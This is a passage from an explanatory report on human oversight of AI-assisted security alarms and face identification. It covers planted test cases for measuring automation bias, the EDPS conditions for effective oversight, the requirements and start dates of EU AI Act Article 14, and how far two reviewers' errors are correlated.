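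*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods to measure how often people accept advice. When participants gave a first judgment that disagreed with the AI's, the researchers counted how many switched. When participants gave no first judgment, the researchers compared them with a group that had no AI. The first method is more direct, but asking for a first judgment can itself reduce overreliance. The first method therefore suits the depot, where the screen always asks for a first judgment, better than a centre where operators normally see the software's answer straight away.

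### Keeping a test from becoming an emergency

As with the short practice tests, the system should reveal a planted alarm before anyone can send a patrol, ideally as soon as the operator chooses a response. An operator could still send guards by phone before then, and at Kenwood a phone call restarted a closed alert. So a duty supervisor should hold a list of the day's tests, and guards should confirm the alarm number with the supervisor before they set off.

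The live cameras have to keep running during a test, and a real alarm at the same site should end the test at once. The centre should suspend testing on windy nights, when every extra half-minute lengthens the queue.

Operators could also mistake a real alarm for a test. The centre expects about two real intruders a day, so if it planted ten more, five out of six intruders on the screen would be fake. Operators would stay in practice, but they might start to assume that any obvious intruder was a test. With two planted a day, half the intruders would still be fake, and getting through 719 cases would take almost a year. The centre could run most of the cases in a training room, where nobody can trigger a response, and use a small number of live tests to check whether people are less careful when they don't know they are being tested.

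### False assumptions about oversight

An operator may recognise an error and still be unable to act on it. The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

The EDPS gives examples of organisations that wrongly assumed these conditions were in place. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with welfare claims to recover supposed overpayments, staff were responsible for checking the debt notices.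 Many approved them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

A centre can repeat either mistake even with an excellent screen. If a supervisor complains about every wasted guard visit, operators will learn to close doubtful alarms, even though they can still send a guard. Planted cases can reveal this if the centre scores the response as well as the label. An operator who presses "person" but doesn't send anyone probably has a problem with her instructions rather than with recognising people.

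Explanations also do not always help people oversee a system. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple, easily understood explanations. The EDPS also objects to using human oversight to justify a defective system. The invented example shows why. Operators at the new site are as skilled as before, but they make more than twice as many errors because the software gives them worse lists.

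### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

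Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. Awareness is a modest goal, since people who have seen a system make mistakes can still follow the next one. The article sets no maximum rate for accepting wrong outputs and doesn't require tests with planted errors. But a warning and an override button alone are poor evidence that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a test with known errors would be much better.

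The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Some police forces may therefore be able to act after a single check.

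The depot's alarm would probably fall outside this rule. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page says that thermal cameras that only detect human presence are not high-risk, and gives the example of a system that warns a security team about trespassers on railway tracks. If the depot instead used software to identify a suspected burglar from its camera pictures, the system would be high-risk and the two-person rule could apply. These examples aren't final, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) were still a draft in May 2026. A monitoring system could also be high-risk for other reasons, for instance if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure.

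Article 14 does not apply yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted that year, postponed them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For high-risk systems in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, they start in August 2028. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, did not change the wording of Article 14.

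A broader duty already applies to ordinary systems like the depot's. Providers and organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the staff's training and the setting in which the AI is used. Under the amended article, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A centre could meet this duty with a training course and still not know whether its operators follow wrong assessments.

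In the United States, the nuclear rule described at the start requires somebody to determine whether an alarm is genuine. It applies to nuclear sites, so it doesn't govern how a school or a police force should review a gun alert. The Kenwood lawsuit may give some indication of what care a court expects.

### Are two reviewers independent?

A second reviewer adds most when her errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Suppose each accepts 20 per cent of wrong identifications. The share that both accept is

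*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is 0.2 and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, both accept 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they accept 12 per cent, and if they always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 20.

Two people who see the same ranked list are unlikely to be independent in this sense, even if they never speak to each other. Both see the same lookalike at the top, with the same score, and compare it with the same blurred picture. In the Mayfield case, colleagues who checked the fingerprint agreed with the examiner's mistake. If the second reviewer also knows the first one's answer, the correlation will probably be even higher.

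The law may still accept the two people's checks as separate. Under a recital (an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), one of the two can be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of their separate verifications could be sufficient. Such logs can prove that two people pressed "confirm", but not that the second looked at the faces before reading the ranking.

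The EDPS distinguishes between sequential review, in which one person checks another's decision, and parallel review, in which both judge at the same time without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review keeps the reviewers from influencing each other, but the shared list can still influence both. To reduce the list's influence, the second reviewer could see the candidates in random order and without scores, or begin with the two photographs and no software result. Evidence from another source would help more, because shuffling the list doesn't make it easier to tell a lookalike from the right person.

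Planted cases can show how much protection a second reviewer adds. If two reviewers each accept 20 per cent of 246 planted wrong identifications, and their errors are independent, they will both accept about ten of the same ones. If they both accept about 30, their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, and the centre is getting much less protection than two independent reviewers would give it.

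Requiring both people to agree also means that more correct identifications go unconfirmed. If each person confirms 90 per cent of them and their errors are unrelated, both confirm only 81 per cent. That may be acceptable when a wrong match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. At the depot, where a missed intruder costs 50 times as much as a guard visit, the patrol should go out if either reviewer thinks someone may be inside the fence.
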